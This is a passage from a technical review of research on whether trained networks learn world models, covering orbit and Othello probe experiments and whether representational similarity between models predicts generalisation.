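The third model has a perfect R-IB although it has learned nothing about the states, so both measures are needed. Even the first model has a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labelling gives the two states the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

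For continuous quantities such as force, two predictions are rarely identical, so the test measures the average distance, over the datasets, between the predictions for two inputs. It compares this with the distance for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the tested model relies on the state, the two distances should match.

### How it differs from reading out a quantity

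This test uses the theory only to determine which inputs share a state, so it doesn't matter how the model encodes the state. Ordinary probes are more sensitive to the encoding. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work on the board game Othello in which probes gave different results depending on whether the researchers described the pieces by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was. Both descriptions define the same states, so the inductive bias probe gives the same result with either.

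A probe can also miss a fault in how a model uses the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), using a program that swings up a pole on a simulated cart. They gave the program the exact state but added noise to the rule it used to predict the next state. A probe could still read the state perfectly at every noise level, but the program's longer predictions and its control of the pole got worse.

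### Orbits without Newton's law

The main experiment follows an episode in the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and his laws also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

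They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Half the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million weights. Transformers usually work with tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, so the team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. Together, the bins covered 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each was about 2 million kilometres wide.

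After training on 20 billion tokens, the transformer predicted positions in held-out solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was less than a thousandth of the error from a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

The model did badly on the inductive bias probe. The team fine-tuned copies of it on 100 datasets of 100 examples, in which each answer was a weighted sum of the six numbers that describe an orbit's state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

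The next test used force itself, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The team fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. The task was feasible, because a very simple method that received the true state and used the two most similar labelled points predicted the forces well.

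### Symbolic regression as a check

Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to find out what law the transformer's predictions did follow. This method builds many formulas from operations such as addition, division and sine, and looks for one that fits the data closely without being too long. The data were the sizes of the forces that the transformer predicted, and the formulas could use *m*₁, *m*₂ and *r*.

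The team first fine-tuned the transformer on forces from 10,000 systems. For 1,000 of these systems, the team held out most of the points but included two from each in the training data. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, the transformer then only had to work out how the force varies with distance. The team ran the symbolic regression on five random samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's predictions |
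|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The method recovered Newton's law from every sample when applied to the oracle's predictions, but its formulas for the transformer are not even roughly right. Those for samples 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance. Apart from a constant factor, they can only take values between 0.54 and 1, whereas 1/*r*² alone varies almost 20,000-fold across the simulated orbit sizes.

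Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples come from the same fine-tuned model, so the different formulas don't mean that it stores five laws. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it finds even if the predictions follow no simple formula, and the result can change with the sample. The search therefore provides strong evidence when it keeps finding the same correct law, as it did for the oracle. A failed search mainly shows that no short formula of the permitted kind describes the predictions well.

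The star's much greater mass does not seem to explain the failure. The team trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and made the test easier by asking only about orbits for which the model had seen two answers. The results were still poor, and the force in the fitted law fell off as 1/*e*^*r*.

### Positions on a line and an Othello board

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on two simpler problems. In the first, which they call a lattice, the sequence lists an agent's moves along a short line (left, right or stay), and the state is the agent's position. In the second, the sequence is a game of Othello and the state is the board. They trained the networks only to predict the next move.

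In Othello, two random games that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A model that only recognised reordered moves would therefore appear to track the board. To prevent this, the team used 210 openings that all contained the same ten moves.

Each cell in the table gives R-IB followed by D-IB, for the five-position line and for Othello. The "untrained" networks started the small tasks from random weights. Standard errors are mostly 0.02 to 0.03.

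| Network | Line, untrained | Line, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.24, 0.99 | 0.56, 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.51, 0.67 | 0.65, 0.45 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.67, 0.59 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.60, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.49, 0.94 | 0.59, 0.73 |

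On the line, the five trained networks' top predictions were always legal moves, and training clearly raised R-IB for all of them. Scores were higher when the line had fewer positions. The transformer did worse than the other four, which all carry a running summary of the sequence from step to step.

The Othello results are weaker. The trained networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time in one version of the paper and more than 99% in another, but training lowered D-IB in every case. The untrained transformer did better than the trained one on both measures.

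The trained networks may be tracking the set of legal moves instead of the whole board. Many different boards allow the same next moves, and training a network to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them. When the team fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, a wrong reconstruction often still allowed exactly the right moves. D-IB also supports this explanation. For the transformer, it was 0.45 when two different boards allowed the same moves and 0.59 when they didn't. The other networks showed a similar gap, except the LSTM (0.447 and 0.448).

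### Do the scores predict success on new tasks?

To see whether scores on the inductive bias probe matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three tasks that depend on the board, such as deciding which player has more pieces. Training on games first helped every network on every task. It raised the transformer's accuracy at deciding who has more pieces from 79.8% to 88.9%. Yet the untrained transformer had better scores on the probe.

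The paper combines the two measures in the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reports its correlation with accuracy on the three tasks, without a sign, as 0.44, 0.75 and 0.54. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that networks with better scores learn the new tasks better. But recalculating the correlations from the same tables shows that all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse.

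Part of the problem is that the ratio becomes very large when D-IB is close to 1. The untrained recurrent network had a D-IB of 0.987, so its ratio was 0.240/0.013 = 18, the highest of all. Yet it had the lowest R-IB and was among the least accurate networks on every task. A network that answers erratically gives different answers to most inputs, so it will often give different answers to inputs in different states. Without this network, the correlations are weaker but still negative. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.2 to 0.5, but ten networks are too few to establish a relationship of that size.

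The scores also depend on how many examples are in the small datasets. As the number rose from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's R-IB on Othello fell from 0.84 to 0.55 and its D-IB rose from 0.28 to 0.80. A single pair of scores is therefore hard to interpret without testing an untrained network in the same way.

### Smooth space, stable predictions and a short memory

The orbit result could mean that transformers cannot learn Newton's law, or only that this one did not. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the model's design.

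Liu and colleagues began with the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin as a token whose embedding, a list of numbers, starts out random, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. They trained linear probes on the token embeddings of the original transformer and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In these reconstructed coordinates, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds.

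With simple waves in one dimension, they measured how this map of space depends on the number of bins, *V*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But with 7,000 bins, adding data helped less as the dataset grew, and using more numbers per token did not help. Reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

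Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. When a network uses its own predictions as the input for further predictions, small errors accumulate, and the simulated planet soon fell into the star or flew away. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input:

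$$L = \sum_i \big\lVert r_{i+1} - f(r_i + \sigma\epsilon_i,\; r_{i-1} + \sigma\epsilon_{i-1},\; \ldots)\big\rVert^2$$

Here *f* is the network, *r* a position, ε random noise and σ its size. With moderate noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than the best choice of bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when the training set was large, as it was in the original study.

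The last change was to the context, the number of past positions that the network can use. In Newton's mechanics, the position and velocity of a planet determine its next position, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. For a short time step Δ*t*, a standard approximation is

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,r_t}{\lVert r_t \rVert^3}$$

where *M* is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the pull of the star. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to calculate something like the force. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

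Linear probes showed this difference. The quantities in the table that describe the ellipse are its long and short half-axes and a vector along the long axis.

| Positions in context | Force: R² | Shape and direction of the ellipse: R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the representation changed gradually from Newton's description to Kepler's as the context grew. The networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, so someone choosing by benchmark score would have picked Kepler's description.

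### What the reply changes

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent gravitational force, so the original failure was due to a particular design, not to transformers in general. This is compatible with the original study, because Vafa explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the team was asking whether models have so far progressed from predictions to world models, not whether they can.

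It also shows that a theory other than Newton's law could explain the transformer's accuracy. Vafa and colleagues calculated their orbits from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved in a perfect ellipse. Such data don't favour a network that represents forces over one that fits ellipses. Forces and ellipses are both valid descriptions of the same motion, as the energy and the Lagrangian are for a weight on a spring. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares the ellipse method to how people predict a ball's flight by extending its curve rather than solving Newton's equations.

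Which description a network uses matters once the task changes. A network that only continues ellipses would go wrong if a second star bent the planet's path, and it can't directly predict forces. Orbits disturbed by other bodies would better test which description a network uses, and adding them to the training data would make it more likely to learn more than ellipses.

But Liu and colleagues greatly simplified the problem by giving every star the same mass and using a single short time step. The force per unit of planet mass then depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. In the original data the star's mass varied, and a context of two positions would not have been enough to infer it. At six-month steps, a planet like Mercury would also complete about two orbits between observations, which makes the approximation above useless.

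Liu and colleagues also chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Researchers studying an unknown system would not know how much history to remove, and if they chose by accuracy they would keep the long context. The evidence that the short-context network represents force comes only from linear probes, with the best layer reported for each quantity. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their network would generalise from a small new task as Newton's law requires.

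The poor map of space may not explain the original failure either. The original transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had more precise information about position than the linear probe could recover from its token embeddings (R² of 0.86). Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form.

### Does fine-tuning erase what the test is looking for?

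A second reply is that the test was at fault. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original transformer did encode force and that fine-tuning destroyed the information. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network, using 50 test sets outside the range of its training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
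|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most, and the network's individual units became less closely related to the planet's speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but not the test on 10,000 systems, where the star's mass varied.

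Their evidence that the frozen network contains Newton's law is also incomplete. They chose the layer for the probe by its results on the same 50 test sets, and they did not compare the network with an untrained one. When they applied symbolic regression to the probe's output, the best formula contained 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover sine term. Two simpler candidates had no 1/*r*² term.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. The team tested a network that had failed to learn a simulation of exploding stars. A linear probe on the frozen network predicted the energy with a correlation of about 0.2, but fine-tuning the whole network raised this to 0.71 by teaching it something its original training had not.

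The correlation of 0.91 suggests that a linear probe can recover the force from the frozen network, but the correlation of 0.05 suggests that the network does not use this information when all its weights can change. The second result matters more for a laboratory that plans to fine-tune a foundation model on its own small dataset. The first is the better guide if the laboratory can keep the weights frozen and train only a small readout.

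## Whether agreement in representation predicts performance on new data

A laboratory that keeps a foundation model's weights frozen needs the model's representation to be useful for cases outside the training data. Checking the representation helps predict whether it will be useful only if models that pass the check also do better on new cases, and they don't always. In the Othello experiments, networks with higher combined scores on the inductive bias probe tended to do worse on new tasks.

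Researchers have compared models' representations with one another, with human judgements and with brain activity. Most of this work looks for correlations across existing models, which also differ in size and training data. A few experiments change how closely a model's representations agree with a reference and measure the effect on new tasks.

### Nearest neighbours in two models

The individual numbers in two models' embeddings don't correspond to each other, so researchers often compare nearest neighbours. For each molecule, they find the *k* molecules with the most similar embeddings in each model and count how many are on both lists. Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) also accounts for how similar the shared neighbours are.

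The table shows the nearest neighbours of molecule A in an invented example with *k* = 3. The similarities are centred, meaning the average similarity has been subtracted.

| Neighbour of A | Similarity in model 1 | Similarity in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | (not in the nearest three) |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| E | (not in the nearest three) | 0.4 |

The models share two neighbours out of three, B and D. CKNNA multiplies the two similarities for each shared neighbour, adds the products, and divides by a total that makes a model's score with itself equal to 1:

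$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(0.8^2+0.6^2+0.5^2)(0.7^2+0.6^2+0.4^2)}} = 0.77$$

The full calculation sums the products over all molecules before dividing. Including all pairs of molecules instead of only shared neighbours gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), an older measure that reflects the overall layout of the representation.

### Convergence among models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CKNNA to compare 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, others take molecules written as text, and others take protein sequences or structures. The comparison also included general-purpose language models. The researchers gave the models the same 50,000 structures and took the embeddings from the last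 hidden layer. They set *k*, the number of nearest neighbours, to 25, so two unrelated models would share about 0.05% of their neighbours by chance.

Models that read the same kind of input agreed strongly. Text-based and atom-based models agreed less with each other, though still more than vision and language models had in earlier work. Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best cross-input pairs for small molecules.

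To test whether agreement in representation is associated with accuracy, the team compared the models' energy predictions. The models had trained on energies calculated in two different ways, so the team first subtracted the part of the energy that a simple formula can predict from the number of atoms of each element. Suppose a material's true energy is −50.0 electronvolts and the formula gives −49.0, leaving a remainder of −1.0. A model predicts −52.3, and a formula fitted to its own predictions gives −51.5, leaving −0.8. The model's error is 0.2 electronvolts after the subtraction, compared with 2.3 before it.

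On 1,000 materials from the OMat24 dataset, models with smaller errors had representations closer to those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. But most of the models had trained on OMat24, so the data was familiar to them. Shared training data could also explain part of the trend, because training on OMat24 should lower a model's error on these materials, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that models trained on the same data resembled one another more than models that shared only a design. The trend within model families is better evidence. For example, three versions of EquiformerV2 trained on the same data, and the larger ones were both more accurate and closer to UMA Medium.

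The team found a similar trend on QM9, a set of small molecules unlike the materials most of the atom-based models had trained on. For this test, the team used distance correlation, which compares all the pairwise distances in two representations. More accurate models had representations closer to that of the best model, a version of Orb V3.

MACE-OFF was an exception. It was accurate on QM9, but its representation was unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its representation transfers poorly, and note that Orb V3 does much better on a more varied chemical benchmark. However, MACE-OFF was trained on organic molecules and most of the others on inorganic materials, so the difference may come from the training data. A chemist who chose models by agreement in representation would have rejected one that was accurate on the molecules of interest.

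### Shared knowledge and shared ignorance

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the models on OMol25, a dataset of larger and more complex molecules that were unfamiliar to most of them. One of their measures was information imbalance. For each molecule, they found its nearest neighbour in model 1 and looked up that neighbour's rank in model 2. If the average rank among *N* molecules is *r*, the imbalance is approximately

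$$\Delta(1 \to 2) \approx \frac{2r}{N}$$

With 50,000 molecules, an average rank of 500 gives an imbalance of 0.02, so neighbours in model 1 also tend to be close together in model 2. Randomly chosen neighbours would have an average rank of about 25,000, which gives an imbalance of about 1.

| | Familiar materials (OMat24) | Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy predictions | Accurate for the best models | Poor for almost all models |
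| Information imbalance | High between weak models, which had learned different things | Low between almost all models |
| Local agreement (CKNNA) | Higher | Lower |
| What similar models had in common | Training data | Architecture |

The two measures of agreement moved in opposite directions, but the results are compatible. A neighbour in one model that ranks 500th of 50,000 in the other contributes to a low imbalance but adds nothing to CKNNA, which counts only the nearest 25. On the unfamiliar molecules, the models shared a rough layout but fewer close neighbours.

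Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto similar representations that lacked important chemical information. Simple properties such as a molecule's size or composition might produce this similarity. It may not require training, since Svatko and colleagues found that trained and untrained networks ranked gene pairs in much the same order. Comparing the models with untrained copies of the same architectures would show how much of their agreement depends on training.

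High agreement can mean that the models have learned the same facts or that they all lack the same facts. The only way to tell which is to measure the correct answer for some of the new cases. The difference matters to anyone who treats several models as independent opinions. Suppose five models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. All five are wrong together on only 0.03% of the questions if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they always make the same mistakes.

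### How to read a similarity score

A high similarity score can also come from the size of the models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They identified two ways larger models can seem more alike than they are.

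Wider representations can raise CKA even when they are unrelated. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, with *d* numbers for each of *n* items, CKA averages about *d*/(*n* + *d*). It is about 0.5 when *d* equals *n*, and 0.89 when *d* is eight times *n*, which was the highest ratio among the vision and language models compared. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores.

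To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one model, so that each image goes with the wrong caption, and find the highest score again. They use the same shuffle for every layer and repeat the process many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. This adjustment was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language model's ability.

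| Measure of agreement | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (compares overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The neighbour-based measures hardly changed, because chance overlap depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the width of the representation. This supports using CKNNA for the models of matter. The QM9 trend is less certain, because it came from only 1,000 molecules and a measure based on all distances. Calibrating the QM9 scores would make the trend more convincing.

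Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that convergence in overall layout "remains open".

A different weakness of neighbour-based scores is that they depend on how many items the researcher includes. With few items, two models may have the same nearest neighbour for an item only because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, its nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. When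 they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The share stayed stable when *k*, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the collection, so the two models agreed on broad categories but not on fine distinctions.

Scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed from similar numbers of items and neighbours. Edamadaka and colleagues varied *k* from 2 to 2,500 and found that the order of their scores stayed mostly the same.

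The shuffle also has to suit the data. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped items need restricted shuffles, just as biologists shuffle drug labels within a batch. For molecules, a team could shuffle only among those with the same chemical formula, so that composition alone could not explain any agreement above the null.

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show how to translate one representation into the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted a linear map between two models and then added a random rotation. The map's R² fell to about −0.96, worse than always predicting the average, but CKA stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the map. A laboratory transferring a probe from one model to another should therefore test the map on held-out items.

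### Similar representations and similar accuracy

Welsch, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Model Performance to Embedding Distributions in Molecular Machine Learning*, asked whether agreement limits how much two models can differ in accuracy. They proved a result for linear regression, in which the largest possible gap in error depends on

$$\operatorname{rank}(X) + \operatorname{rank}(Z) - 2 \cdot \text{CKA}(X, Z)$$

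Here *X* and *Z* are the two representations, and the rank is the number of independent directions in each. Higher agreement lowers the limit. But neither error can exceed 1, so the limit is informative only when this expression is below 1. Since CKA is at most 1, that requires each representation to have a single independent direction. The team acknowledges that the limit may be loose, and for realistic networks the theorem provides almost no guarantee.

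The experimental evidence is stronger. Welsch and colleagues used 661 datasets that sort molecules into two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic. For each dataset, they trained small networks on four descriptions of the molecules: chemical properties, a list of substructures, and embeddings from two pretrained models. They then measured CKA between the last hidden layers and compared the networks' accuracy.

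The gaps in accuracy varied widely when agreement was low, but large gaps were much rarer than expected by chance when agreement was high (p = 0.0001). However, 635 of the 661 datasets concern toxicity, and the full set contains only 45,134 different molecules, so the datasets are not independent tests.

The result concerns only the difference between two models. Two networks with nearly identical representations can both be inaccurate, as the models of matter were on unfamiliar molecules. Welsch and colleagues conclude that if different descriptions of the molecules lead to similar representations, switching between them is unlikely to help, and a laboratory should collect more data. If the representations differ, they consider other descriptions worth trying.

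### Agreement among repeated predictions

Agreement can also help a user judge a single prediction. In their co-folding study, Broster and colleagues compared each model's 25 predictions only with one another. For each predicted ligand pose, they took the distances to the three closest other poses, capped them at 2 ångströms and divided them by 2. The score is 1 minus the average of these values across all 25 poses. A pose whose closest neighbours are 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0 ångströms away has values of 0.1, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.45, so it contributes 0.55.

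This score separated correct predictions from incorrect ones better than the models' own confidence in how the ligand and protein fit together (0.866 compared with 0.757, where guessing scores 0.5). The average distance between poses did nearly as well (0.848), so the exact formula matters little. Confidence also helped little in choosing among the 25 poses. The pose with the highest confidence was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. One reason is that for about three quarters of the structures, a model's poses were all correct or all incorrect.

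Agreement was also informative for unfamiliar structures. The top prediction was correct in 82% of the 205 cases where the poses agreed closely although the structure was unlike the training data. It was correct in only 31% of the 212 cases where the poses agreed poorly although the structure was similar to the training data. Broster and colleagues compared every prediction with a measured structure, so this is direct evidence that agreement is associated with correctness on new cases.

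The relationship could still fail for other kinds of input. The models that left ATP in a ruined binding pocket might make the same error in all 25 predictions. Repeating the test on those altered proteins would show whether agreement helps detect the error. Broster and colleagues also point out that a crystal structure shows only one state, while a real ligand may move between several poses. A model that reproduced this movement correctly would have a lower agreement score.

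### Human judgements and brain activity

Human judgements and brain activity provide a reference outside the models, so a model can't match them just by sharing another model's mistakes. In *The challenge of representation learning*, Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023) tested 26 image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, with ImageNet accuracies from 55.2% to 79.6%. They compared the similarities between each model's embeddings with five sets of human data. In one, people rated the similarity of 3,000 pairs of photographs, and in another, they decided as quickly as possible whether two photographs were identical.

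More accurate classifiers did not match the human data better. The best overall match came from a layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 model with an accuracy of 66.3%. The similarities from that layer had a rank correlation of 0.774 with the photograph ratings. Günther and colleagues suggest that the way developers train and score classifiers may be responsible. Mistaking one kind of salamander for another counts as much as mistaking it for a toaster, so training does little to make a model place the two salamanders close together.

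Later work on brain activity found the opposite pattern. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. They trained a linear model for each small brain region to predict its activity from a vision model's embeddings, then tested the linear model on held-out photographs. Vision models with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted brain activity better, and their representations were more similar to those of the most accurate model.

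The two studies tested different models and used different methods. Günther and colleagues compared distances, which can hide weakly represented features, while Yu and colleagues fitted linear models, which can detect them. An accurate classifier might therefore contain information that matches brain activity even if its distances don't match human judgements.

Neither study shows that resembling people makes a model generalise better. Yu and colleagues use "generalization" to mean ImageNet performance and did not test the models under distribution shift. They found that larger models with more training data had a lower local intrinsic dimension, meaning that an embedding's nearest neighbours spread out in fewer directions. Models with a lower local dimension were more accurate and matched the brain better. Scale could therefore improve both accuracy and the match with the brain, even if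 neither improves the other.

### Changing the agreement and measuring the effect

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the agreement within one model. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this with several vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They adjusted the representation of a large vision model using 4.7 million responses in which people chose the odd one out of three images. This raised the model's agreement with people's choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Given how often people disagree with each other, the highest agreement they could expect was 66.7%.

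The team, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, then used this adjusted model to judge 10 million sets of three ImageNet images, and fine-tuned other models to reproduce its judgements. A penalty kept each model's weights close to their original values.

The largest changes were in how the models arranged broad categories. Before fine-tuning, ViT-B, a standard classifier, placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, it placed them near other animals. On the task of choosing the odd one out of three very different things, its agreement with the majority of people rose from 36.1% to 65.7%. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time.

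Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the representations on new tasks by training a linear classifier on top of each.

| Test | Effect of fine-tuning on human-like judgements |
|---|---|
| Ten image datasets, with one labelled example per class | Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset |
| Four benchmarks with different subgroups in training and testing, such as different kinds of animal within one class | Accuracy rose for every model on every benchmark |
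| ImageNet-A, natural photographs that models tend to misclassify | Accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points |

These results are better evidence than a correlation across models, because each model is compared with itself. But during fine-tuning the models also learned from a large and capable teacher, which might have helped them even without the human judgements. A stricter control would be to fine-tune the same models on the judgements the teacher made before it was adjusted.

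Additional training on ImageNet images is another possible explanation, since the four subgroup benchmarks also use ImageNet images. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because ViT-B had already been trained on ImageNet with labels and still improved especially strongly on those benchmarks.

Closer agreement with people is not always better. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two ways to adjust a representation, in which the method that matched people slightly better did worse on other tasks than one designed to preserve each image's nearest neighbours. They also note that human judgements contain errors and may vary between cultures. Most of their tests used categories that people had defined, so human judgements were a suitable guide. Those judgements might be a poor guide to cell images, where people may not notice the differences that matter.

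Other ways of changing a representation provide less evidence about generalisation. Edamadaka and colleagues cite two generative models, one for images and one for molecular shapes, that developers trained to match a pretrained model's representation. Both trained faster as a result, but faster training doesn't show that a model does better on new cases. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found no consistent relationship between how much of their internal structure stayed the same and how well they generalised. Some developers had frozen most of the network or changed it very little, so its structure stayed similar whether or not it suited the new task.

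A biology laboratory could adapt the Muttenthaler experiment by fine-tuning two copies of a cell model for the same amount of training. The first copy would learn to match known protein relationships, and the second would learn to match the same relationships with the protein names shuffled. If the first copy did better on images from a new laboratory showing perturbations of genes left out of the fine-tuning, the improvement would have to come from the biological knowledge.
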